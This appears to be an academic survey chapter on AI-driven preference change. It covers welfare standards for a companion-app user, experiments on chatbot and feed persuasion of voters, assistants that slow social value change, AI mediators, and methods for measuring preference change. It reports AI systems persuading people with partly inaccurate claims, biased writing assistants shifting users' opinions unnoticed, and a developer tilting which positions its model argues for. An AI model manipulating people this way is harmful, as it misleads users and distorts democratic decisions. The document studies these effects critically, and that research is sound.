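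### Letting people choose their preferences

People sometimes choose how to see things, and *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model of such choices. A person adopts a "worldview" that shapes how she judges her experiences. When she considers a new worldview, she judges the future by both her current one, with weight λ, and the new one, with weight 1 − λ. Her "mindset flexibility" determines these weights, and a lower λ means she is more flexible.

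Before she uses the app, Ruth values staying as she is at 10 and becoming someone who prefers the app at 4λ + 8(1 − λ) = 8 − 4λ. The second value is at most 8, so she would not choose to change, however flexible she is. Once she has changed, staying with the app is worth 8 to her, and going back is worth 2λ + 10(1 − λ) = 10 − 8λ. She would go back only if she were very flexible, with λ below 1/4. Otherwise, she would keep a preference she would not have chosen to acquire.

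Bernheim and colleagues also consider naive people, who expect to keep whatever worldview they adopt next. They prove that each time such a person changes course, she moves to a life that she will value more, under the worldview that suits it, than she valued the last one, so she never returns to a life she has left. Ruth's move from 10 to 8 is a fall rather than a rise, which suggests that something other than her own choice of outlook caused it.

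The model explains how people choose. To use it as a standard of welfare, one has to add the assumption that a change benefits a person if she would have chosen it. An evaluator would then describe the new habits and outlook to people before they start using the app, and ask whether they want them. An app that changes Ruth slightly every evening never gives her that choice.

### Improvement in small steps

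Von Weizsäcker avoids comparing points between selves. In his model, people's preferences depend on what they are used to, and they value what they have more highly than they would if they were used to something else. He calls these preferences adaptive too, but he also calls the tendency "preference conservatism", which distinguishes it from the fox's narrower case. Ruth fits his model because she prefers whichever way of life she is used to.

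A direct move from friends to the app, or back, is therefore never an improvement by the preferences she has when she makes it. Von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from one to the other in smaller steps, each an improvement by her preferences at the time. Suppose she could divide her evenings between friends and the app. While she is used to friends alone, she values that life at 10 and the mixture at 11. Once she is used to the mixture, she values it at 7 and the app alone at 9. She can then move from friends to the mixture to the app and welcome each step. If no such series of steps leads back, he would rank the app above friends.

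His *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) assumes that preferences vary continuously, that more of every good is always better, and that preferences meet a technical requirement of regularity. Under these conditions, it proves that a series of improvements never returns to its starting point if and only if preferences are conservative in this way. Economists can then rank ways of life consistently even though tastes change.

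Without these conditions, the result can fail. In his counterexample, a person who is used to A prefers B to A and A to C. Once used to B, she prefers C to B and B to A. Once used to C, she prefers A to C and C to B. Her preferences are conservative, yet she would happily go from A to B to C and back to A. Time with a companion app does not obviously meet the conditions, because more of it is not always better. In his basic model, preferences also change only through a person's own consumption, but a chatbot can influence them by arguing with her.

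The ranking also rests on what he calls the Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people offered a series of improvements will choose them over staying where they are, even though they know that their preferences will change. This is plausible for a rising income. But Ruth might refuse the first step if she knew that it would lead to a life she now values at 4.

An earlier paper, von Weizsäcker's *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), describes the opposite tendency, in which people value things less once they have them. Someone with this tendency could make a series of changes, each an improvement by her preferences at the time, and end up where she started. The same might happen to a user whose feed made her tire of every new interest. To apply von Weizsäcker's approach, an evaluator would have to record whether users preferred each new habit to the last when they took it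 up, and whether steps of the same kind could lead them back to their earlier habits.

He also welcomes "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce products that most people would reject beforehand but approve of afterwards. The maker of Ruth's app could claim to be one.

### Happiness, objective goods and opportunities

Other standards don't depend on preferences. Hedonists hold that welfare is how pleasant a person's experiences are. They can't tell from the four numbers in Ruth's table whether she is better off, because people can prefer evenings that make them less happy. An evaluator would instead ask users about their mood at random moments and compare their answers with those of non-users. By this standard, a growing wish for AI companionship is a benefit only if people feel better, and the month-long chatbot trial that measured wellbeing found no lasting gain.

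But moods adapt to circumstances too, and a feed could keep people pleasantly absorbed while they neglected everything else they cared about. Even together, happiness and life satisfaction don't capture everything that matters to people. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) reached that conclusion in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* from a laboratory experiment and surveys about economic decisions. They also found that choices are a flawed measure of welfare, because people's preferences depend on which options they are offered.

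Objective-list theories name things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as friendship, knowledge and health. If the app has displaced Ruth's friendships, she is worse off in that respect, even though she values her evenings at 8. An evaluator would look at whom she sees, what she learns and how she sleeps. One objection is that someone has to write the list, and it may favour a life that Ruth now values at only 2. Some philosophers therefore hold that a life is good for someone only if it is objectively worthwhile and she endorses it. Bykvist points out that if two lives are equally worthwhile, such theories may let her preferences decide between them, which brings back the original problem.

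The economist Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that economists should judge people's opportunities instead of deciding what is good for them. A person can benefit from being able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if her preferences are unstable or inconsistent. For example, a user named Ruth gains an opportunity if she can have an AI app as well as her friends, but loses one if her friends give up on her. An evaluator would check whether users could still return to their old activities, switch to a rival product or cancel easily. The weakness of this standard is that the app could destroy Ruth's wish to see her friends without reducing her opportunities, as long as they kept inviting her.

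### Where the standards conflict

The table gives each standard's verdict on Ruth's move from friends to the app, and what an evaluator would need to measure.

| Standard | What to measure | Verdict on the move |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction afterwards | Her ratings after using the app | Better by 6 |
| Agreement of both measures | Her ranking before and after | None |
| Weighted selves, each judging both lives | Both sets of ratings, and a weight for each self | Worse if the old preferences have more than half the weight |
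| Each life judged by the self who leads it | How much users and similar non-users value their own lives | Worse by 2 |
| Chosen preferences | Whether she would choose the new outlook, and her λ | Worse when judged beforehand |
| Improvement in steps | Her preference at each step, and whether steps lead back | Depends on the steps |
| Happiness | Her mood during ordinary days | Unknown from the ratings |
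| Objective goods | Her friendships, health and learning | Worse if her friendships suffer, unless other goods make up for it |
| Opportunities | Whether her old life remains open to her | No loss if it does |

If Ruth's friends still invite her and she no longer wants to go, she has lost nothing by Sugden's standard, though she has by an objective list that includes friendship. Suppose instead that a video feed has given its users a taste for short clips, and the company then deletes its documentaries, which hardly anyone still watches. Users who no longer want documentaries are as satisfied and happy as before, but they have lost an opportunity, which Sugden's standard counts as a loss. Elster would add that if users stopped wanting documentaries because the feed had made documentaries hard to find, their indifference does not excuse the deletion.

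Small changes in the ratings can also affect the result. If the new Ruth valued her evenings with the app at 12 instead of 8, the move would be an improvement by Bykvist's standard. Under the rule from Bernheim and colleagues' model, the change would be worth 12 − 8λ to her beforehand, so she would choose it only if λ were below 1/4. Requiring both measures to agree would still leave the case undecided, because the old Ruth would still prefer her friends.

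## Preference change and democratic decisions

Ruth's companion app mainly affects Ruth and her friends. If an AI system changed how she votes, the outcome of the vote would also bind people who had never used the system. Political decisions therefore raise a question that measuring her welfare can't answer: why should the losing side accept a majority's decision if somebody else helped to produce the majority's preferences?

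### The argument and its premises

Suppose a country holds a referendum on a tax on AI companies. Half the voters use an assistant made by one of those companies. Over several months, the assistant leads some of them to oppose the tax, which loses by one percentage point. The company that gains from the result also influenced the preferences that produced it, even though nobody bribed a voter or miscounted a ballot.

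1. A democratic decision has authority because it follows from citizens' own preferences or judgements.
2. That authority weakens if those who gain power from the decision also shape those preferences.
3. A few organisations run AI systems that can shape citizens' preferences on a large scale.
4. Those systems can therefore weaken the authority of democratic decisions.

Not all philosophers accept the opening premise. Some think a decision has authority because the procedure was fair and everyone had an equal vote, wherever their preferences came from. Others think it has authority because democracies tend to decide well. A modified version of the argument works on either view. If one company can influence millions of voters, citizens have equal votes but very unequal influence. If the company's assistant misleads voters about the tax, they will probably decide badly.

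### Whether preferences come before politics

The claim that authority weakens when the powerful shape preferences is harder to defend, because the powerful have always shaped them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that parties and interest groups create much of the popular will, as advertisers create demand. He called the result "a manufactured will". He saw democracy as a method of choosing leaders in which politicians compete for votes. On this view, an AI company that influences opinion would be doing what parties, interest groups and advertisers already do. But Schumpeter's method depends on competition, so even he would have reason to worry about a company that could tilt most voters towards one party.

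The political theorist Lisa Disch, in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), also argues that representatives help create the groups they speak for, rather than simply passing on preferences that people already have. Delivery riders, for example, may not see themselves as having a common interest until a union or a party addresses them as workers. Disch judges representation by how well it brings out objections from the people represented. A politician who misdescribes what riders want can expect complaints from riders and criticism from rivals. Private conversations with an AI assistant offer fewer opportunities for such objections, because people cannot see what it tells others.

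Deliberative theorists want political preferences to change through reasons that other people can hear and answer. For example, residents who oppose new housing may come to support it after hearing from people who cannot find a home. A democracy that protected the residents' original opinion from all influence would be worse for it.

Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that preferences are endogenous, meaning that they partly result from the laws, opportunities and information people live with. A government therefore cannot be neutral by satisfying existing preferences, since its own rules helped produce them. He also argued that citizens may use the law to pursue aspirations that their private choices contradict. For example, someone who mostly watches game shows may vote to fund serious broadcasting. In his later work on the internet, Sunstein contrasted consumers'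 freedom to get what they already want with citizens' need to encounter topics and opinions they did not select. A feed can therefore satisfy people as consumers while failing to meet their needs as citizens.

Under Sunstein's argument, an elected legislature may influence preferences after open debate. It would be dangerous to give the same freedom to officials who wanted only to stay in office. State schools also form political values, but in most democracies parents can read the curriculum, and voters can replace the government that wrote it. Because such influence is common, it is not enough to object that powerful people or institutions are shaping preferences. That objection is more plausible when citizens cannot see or answer the influence, or when it has no effective rivals.

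### What a conversation can change

A conversation might convince a voter that a tax on AI companies would raise prices, which is a change of belief. She might then oppose the tax, which is a change of policy attitude, but she could still vote for the party that proposed it because she cares more about hospitals. Most policy attitudes are derived preferences, so they can change while what a person fundamentally wants stays the same. The distinction between derived and fundamental preferences matters less for the democratic argument than for other questions about preference change, because a false belief can distort a referendum as badly as a change in fundamental preferences can.

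The largest experiments so far measured policy attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked to a model instructed to argue for one side. The statements covered a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical version of the AI moved people 9.4 points towards its side, compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

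Facts and evidence worked best. A model told to supply them was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible, while appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. In two American studies, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring or, unlike the British researchers, from interaction.

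The success of factual arguments suggests that the models mainly changed beliefs, and that policy attitudes followed. Some of these beliefs were false, since about a fifth of the models' claims were inaccurate. Changes to the models that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

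In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. It reached double digits in a companion experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which voters probably had weaker loyalties.

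The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election took place that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump AI. Effects were larger around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where people were 6 to 10 points more likely to choose a candidate if the AI had argued for that candidate rather than the main rival. Effects on people's intention to vote at all were less consistent. Americans said they were 2 to 3 points more likely to vote after hearing the case for the candidate they already supported, but Lin and colleagues found no significant overall increase in Canada. All of these results are based on stated intentions, and Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

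Conversation with AI is not always more persuasive than existing methods. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with human advocates on video in two experiments with more than 10,000 people. A chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to public support was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and after five weeks. In the second experiment, chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots were equally persuasive whether they introduced themselves as human or as AI, so legally requiring AI campaigners to disclose that they are AI might not reduce their influence.

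More recent models have done better against people who also had to argue by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared.

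In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

| Experiment | Measure | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 9.4 for a typical AI | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
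| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Support for immigration policies, 1–5 | 0.36 | 0.21 after five weeks |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Preference between candidates, 0–100 | 2–3 | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 12.9 | 1.9 after five to ten months |

A conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect on most people's opinions by a winter election. But these experiments tested one or a few conversations, while many people talk to the same assistant every week. It is not known whether regular use would renew the effect, add to it or make people resistant.

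### From attitudes to election results

Points on an attitude scale are not votes. If every supporter of a candidate moved from 80 to 77, the average would fall by three points and nobody would switch sides. To estimate the effect on an election, one needs to know how many people the system reaches and how many of them change their vote:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters exposed × net share of those who switch

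Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because it takes one from one side and gives it to the other. If half the electorate is exposed and 2 per cent of them switch, 1 per cent of the electorate changes sides and the margin moves by 2 points. That would have been enough to reverse the result of Poland's 2025 presidential runoff, which Karol Nawrocki won by 1.8 points.

The change in the margin depends heavily on the assumptions. If the system reaches only a tenth of voters, the margin moves by 0.4 points. If it reaches half, but a rival system wins back 1.5 per cent of them, the net change is 0.5 points. If two thirds of those who switched return to their old choice by polling day, a 2-point change shrinks to about 0.7. Someone who abstains instead of switching sides changes the margin by one vote rather than two.

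An ordinary campaign's biggest obstacle is reaching voters. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on the effect per person and too little on the number of people reached. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand. Few voters want a long political conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Participants in the 2026 experiments talked for a median of 14 minutes, but the researchers were paying them.

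A company that runs a popular assistant or feed already reaches many voters. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics on their own. The company could affect the answers by changing the system's training or instructions. The experiments do not show that any company has tried to win an election this way, but they do show that the cost of reaching voters protects them much less against the owner of a system they already use than against outside campaigns.

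### Feeds that change political attitudes

Social media companies have had this kind of access to voters for years, yet the best-known experiments found little political effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. This changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

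Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or its chronological feed for seven weeks. Some users had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept their existing feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose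 posts still appeared in the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches a feed's algorithm off could therefore miss a change that happened years earlier.

The users who had to switch the algorithm on had previously chosen the chronological feed, so they may have differed from other users in ways that affected their responses. The effects also seem to have been limited to Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed which party people identified with, and the researchers did not report an effect on votes. Still, participants ranked policy areas by importance, so this experiment measured something closer to a political preference than most persuasion studies do.

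*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that changed feeds more precisely. For a week before the 2024 US election, a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to opponents or support for undemocratic practices up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users, or left the feeds unchanged. People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a 100-degree scale, than their control group, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties.

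About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Disch's test would count this sort of influence against a system, because people cannot object to a change in ranking they do not notice. But the experiment measured feelings about opponents, and it did not follow people for long enough to show whether those feelings lasted. Someone can feel colder towards the other party without changing her vote, especially if she would never have voted for it.

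### Assistants that help people write

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions even when it isn't presented as a source of political advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, some had one that suggested text against it, and others wrote alone. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

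Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments on issues such as the death penalty. Biased suggestions from the assistant again moved people's opinions in the direction of the bias, and had more effect than the same kind of argument presented as ordinary text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect.

People who use an assistant to write to a politician or post about an election may therefore change their own minds slightly and pass on the opinion in the assistant's text. A politician who sees many similar messages may mistake a product's default wording for public demand. Both teams measured opinions soon after the task, so their results don't show whether people vote differently weeks later.

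### Who controls the influence

The democratic argument also assumes that a few organisations control persuasive AI, but the evidence for this is mixed. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to select a small open model's replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A party, a charity or a foreign propagandist with a modest budget could do something similar.

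Wider access would weaken the argument about concentration, but it would not make the influence harmless. If both sides of a campaign had equally persuasive systems, their effects might cancel out, as those of rival advertisements sometimes do. Small campaigns could compete better with rich ones. Voters might also become better informed if the systems' claims were true. But competition between persuaders cannot reward honesty if their audience does not recognise it, and in the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had lied.

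Hackenburg and colleagues describe another way power could become concentrated even if everyone had access to the best models. A developer could decide which positions its models will argue for. Suppose both sides in the referendum on the AI tax use the same company's model, and it writes excellent arguments against the tax but weak or heavily qualified ones for it. The company would have an advantage that neither campaign could match, even though both had equal access to the model.

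Intent matters less here than in most definitions of manipulation. An algorithm that promotes conservative posts because they get more clicks may affect an election as much as one that its owner designed to favour conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues measured what X's algorithm promoted but could not determine why. They cite earlier research that found it already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. Deliberate bias would be a stronger reason to blame the owner, but voters on the losing side could also object to unintended bias.

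### Uniform views and collective lock-in

An influence can be acceptable for each person and still harm a society. Suppose millions of people ask the same assistant about housing and it gives each of them a reasonable argument for building towers. Each might be grateful, but the country could lose the minority who would have argued for something else. Democracies rely on minorities being able to become majorities, and without this one the country might not notice if towers were a mistake.

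*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026, uses a simulation to explore how assistants could slow such changes. Each of 1,000 simulated people has a personal assistant that learns her values and pulls her towards what it has learned. Because the assistant averages her past values, it always pulls her towards older ones. Her neighbours also influence her, and experience draws her towards an "environment", the continually changing set of values that would work best under current conditions.

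For one person whose environment moves at a constant speed, her values lag behind it by

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × speed

where α is the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience. With the simulation's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she is 40 time steps behind. With no influence from the assistant she would be only 20 steps behind, and if α rose to 0.5 she would be 120 behind. An assistant that updated its picture faster would hold her back less.

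Another version of the model lets the environment respond to the population, as laws and institutions respond to voters. When assistants hold people to old values, institutions change more slowly, so people have less change to adapt to. The paper calls this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to the population as fast as people learn from experience, society moves at half the speed of the outside change when assistants have no influence, and at a third with the default assistant settings. Double stagnation is a collective form of the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe for one person.

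In the model, uniformity has a different cause, which is social influence. Suppose one community is best served by values at +1 and another by values at −1. If the communities are connected and people copy their neighbours strongly enough, everyone ends up near 0, which suits neither community. Personal assistants do not cause this, because in a stable environment each assistant eventually matches its user's values and stops shifting them. But when the researchers added a shared set of values chosen by the developer, the pull towards those values reduced differences between communities even without strong social influence.

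The model contains no data about real people, and much of its result follows from its assumptions. Its assistants can only pull people back, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments moved people to new positions. The model also assumes that one set of values is best for each community at any time. The proposed remedy is that an assistant reduces its influence when its user's values fall behind the environment, but someone would have to decide which values count as up to date. Citizens in a democracy often disagree about this. A company that decided it through an assistant's settings would be doing what the democratic argument warns against.

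### AI as a mediator between citizens

AI can also help citizens to influence one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the most widely acceptable drafts. Members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

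The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions also moved closer together. Successful statements reflected the majority's position and included the minority's objections. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

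This is partly the kind of preference change that deliberative theorists want. Nobody gives the system a position to promote, and members can criticise its statements and see them change. But members do not talk to one another directly, so the system determines which of their reasons the others read about and in what words. It also does not check facts, so a group can agree on a statement because its members share a false belief. Because the system selects for wide agreement, using it for every dispute might help a society compromise but reduce the variety of its opinions.

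Later projects have given AI a smaller role. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted proposals for the city's future and voted on one another's ideas online. AI tools from Jigsaw, a Google unit, then sorted and summarised the results. Because residents had already voted, the summary had less opportunity to influence their preferences, though it could still affect which preferences officials noticed. Anyone who doubted the summary could compare it with the votes.

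People may not want an AI mediator even if it works well. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about taking part in political discussions with or without AI. Respondents were less willing to join discussions that used AI and expected them to be of lower quality, especially if they already had doubts about the technology. An assembly with an AI mediator might therefore attract mainly people who trust AI, which would make it unrepresentative on questions such as whether to tax AI companies.

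## How to tell whether a preference changed and whether AI caused it

If a citizen rates a group statement more highly after a session with an AI mediator, she may have changed her mind, or the new wording may express what she thought all along. Researchers can't tell which from the rating alone. To show that an AI system changed her preference, they have to show that the preference changed and that it would not have changed in the same way without the system. Both are difficult because people's behaviour and answers also change for many other reasons.

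### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

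p(R) = π

The observer knows a person's behaviour, π, and wants to find their reward function, R. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, at least three descriptions perfectly fit a man who orders tea whenever a café offers tea and coffee.

| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Tea | He picks what he wants most |
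| Anti-rational | Coffee | He picks what he wants least |
| Indifferent | Neither more than the other | He orders tea whatever he wants |

Watching him order more drinks does not help distinguish the three readings, because they all predict that he will order tea. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that evidence can never change the relative probability of two explanations that predict the same behaviour.

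Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable measure of simplicity, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle such ties here, though scientists often rely on it elsewhere. The anti-rational reading is about as simple as the rational one, since it only reverses the goal and the way of pursuing it. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person would be more complicated than any of the three, because it would have to specify each bias and its strength. The observer therefore needs a normative assumption, meaning one about what people probably want or what counts as choosing sensibly.

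The same ambiguity affects changes in behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can make a person act differently. She may still be acting rationally but want something different, or she may want what she always wanted but be unable to act on it because the machine has overridden that ability. The jazz listener may now prefer ambient music, or she may still prefer jazz and have stopped choosing for herself. A system that ignores the second possibility could show people a manipulative advertisement and infer from their purchases that they like the product.

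People often agree about what someone wants because they share assumptions that they rarely state. Researchers could state, for example, that they assume a person usually picks the option she prefers when both are equally easy to reach and she has time to think. This assumption rules out the anti-rational reading and makes further observations useful. If the streaming service made jazz as easy to play as ambient music and the listener returned to jazz, that would suggest she had played ambient music for months because it was convenient rather than because her taste had changed.

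### What people choose and what they report

Choices have consequences, so people have a reason to take them seriously. But people can choose only among the options they have, and convenience affects what they pick. In a survey, researchers can ask about options that nobody offers and about people's reasons, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the figures were equivalent. People's preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

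Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, when they began using surveys to value things without a market price, such as wildlife. The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a short article on survey design and AI, reports that they found superficial changes to a question affected people's answers, while substantive changes affected them less than they should have. A study of preference change should therefore ask the same question in the same format every time. If the first survey asks people to rate an AI companion and the second asks them to choose between the companion and a friend, the results may differ only because the format changed.

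Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared choices and written instructions as ways of telling an AI what one prefers. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then chose in 13 new pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new choices from a person's earlier choices, 71 per cent from their instructions, and 65 per cent with no information about the person. Two of the earlier choices were as useful as the written instructions if those choices came from the harder or more revealing questions.

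The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions itself after seeing a person's choices, its predictions from those instructions were 73 per cent correct. People who departed more often from standard decision theory were harder to predict by either method, but especially from their own instructions. Participants chose the method that predicted them better for their AI only 56 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

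On average, however, choices had only a small advantage, and the instructions worked better for 28 per cent of participants. The test also favoured choices, because Ellis and Huang measured how well the AI predicted more choices of the same kind from the same session. If someone repeatedly makes a choice she regrets, her past choices will predict the next one well without showing what she would rather do. Researchers who study preference change therefore need both kinds of evidence. If a user opens a companion app every night but says she would rather see her friends, and does see them when invited, the app has probably changed her habits more than her preferences.

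People often form preferences on the spot, so a survey can also create the preference it is meant to measure. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' recorded preferences. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. Someone who has never considered whether she would confide in an AI may likewise form an opinion when surveyed, and then try to be consistent with it a month later.

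### Changes that are only noise

Suppose a survey asks whether people would rather discuss a personal problem with an AI or with a friend, and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of misreporting the person's preference. The researchers repeat the survey a month later. Nobody's preference has changed, but a person will appear to have switched if she misreports it in one survey and not in the other:

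0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If 20 per cent of people really prefer the AI, about 26 per cent will choose it in each survey. Between surveys, 18 per cent of people appear to change their preference, but the overall result stays the same because as many appear to switch in one direction as in the other.

The error becomes more misleading if researchers follow only some of the participants. Among those who chose a friend in the first survey, about 12 per cent will choose the AI in the second. Most of them will have given a wrong answer the second time, but they will seem to have changed their preference. If researchers follow only the people who first chose the AI, they will see an apparent shift towards friends, because about 35 per cent of that group will choose a friend a month later.

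Real change is hard to detect against this noise. If 5 per cent of people truly changed their preference during the month, the share who appeared to switch would rise only from 18 to about 21 per cent. Researchers can estimate the noise by asking the question twice within a few days, before anyone uses the AI. If 18 per cent switch in that time, and researchers can safely assume that nobody really changed, then about 10 per cent of answers misreport the person's preference.

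This rate is realistic, because it is within the 6 to 20 per cent that Keswani and colleagues found for repeated questions about kidney patients. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on, which made it harder for people to recognise a question and repeat their earlier answer. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants passed the attention checks and completed enough sessions for the analysis, so the general public may be less consistent.

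Keswani and colleagues also found signs that people weren't only making random errors at a steady rate. The statistical models they fitted to each session agreed less as the time between sessions grew, whereas steady random error would have left agreement the same however far apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), and it could reflect a real drift in people's views or growing tiredness with the task.

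An AI system can also change how often people misreport their preferences. Suppose that a month with a companion app makes people less sure of their answers, so they misreport their preference 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. If 20 per cent really prefer the AI throughout, the share who say so will rise from 26 to 32 per cent. The additional errors move the result closer to an even split, which can be mistaken for a shift towards AI. Researchers should therefore ask the question twice within a few days at both the beginning and the end of a study.

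### When a choice reveals a preference instead of changing it

For more than fifty years, psychologists used a method Jack Brehm introduced in 1956 to test whether choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rate or rank several items, choose between two they placed close together, then rate or rank all of them again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists concluded that people change their preferences to justify their choices to themselves.

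Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern can appear when preferences are stable. Suppose a student ranks a Monet print seventh and a Kandinsky ninth, then chooses the Kandinsky. She may have liked the Kandinsky more from the start and misranked the two. If so, her second ranking will probably correct the error, even if the choice had no effect on her. When researchers sort items into "chosen" and "rejected", they also sort them by preferences that the first ranking measured imperfectly.

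Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students, who each ranked 15 art prints twice. Half the students followed the usual method and chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking. The other half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one between the two rankings. In the second group it gained 1.75 places, even though those students had not yet chosen. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only 40 students in each, the experiment could have missed a real effect of about one place.

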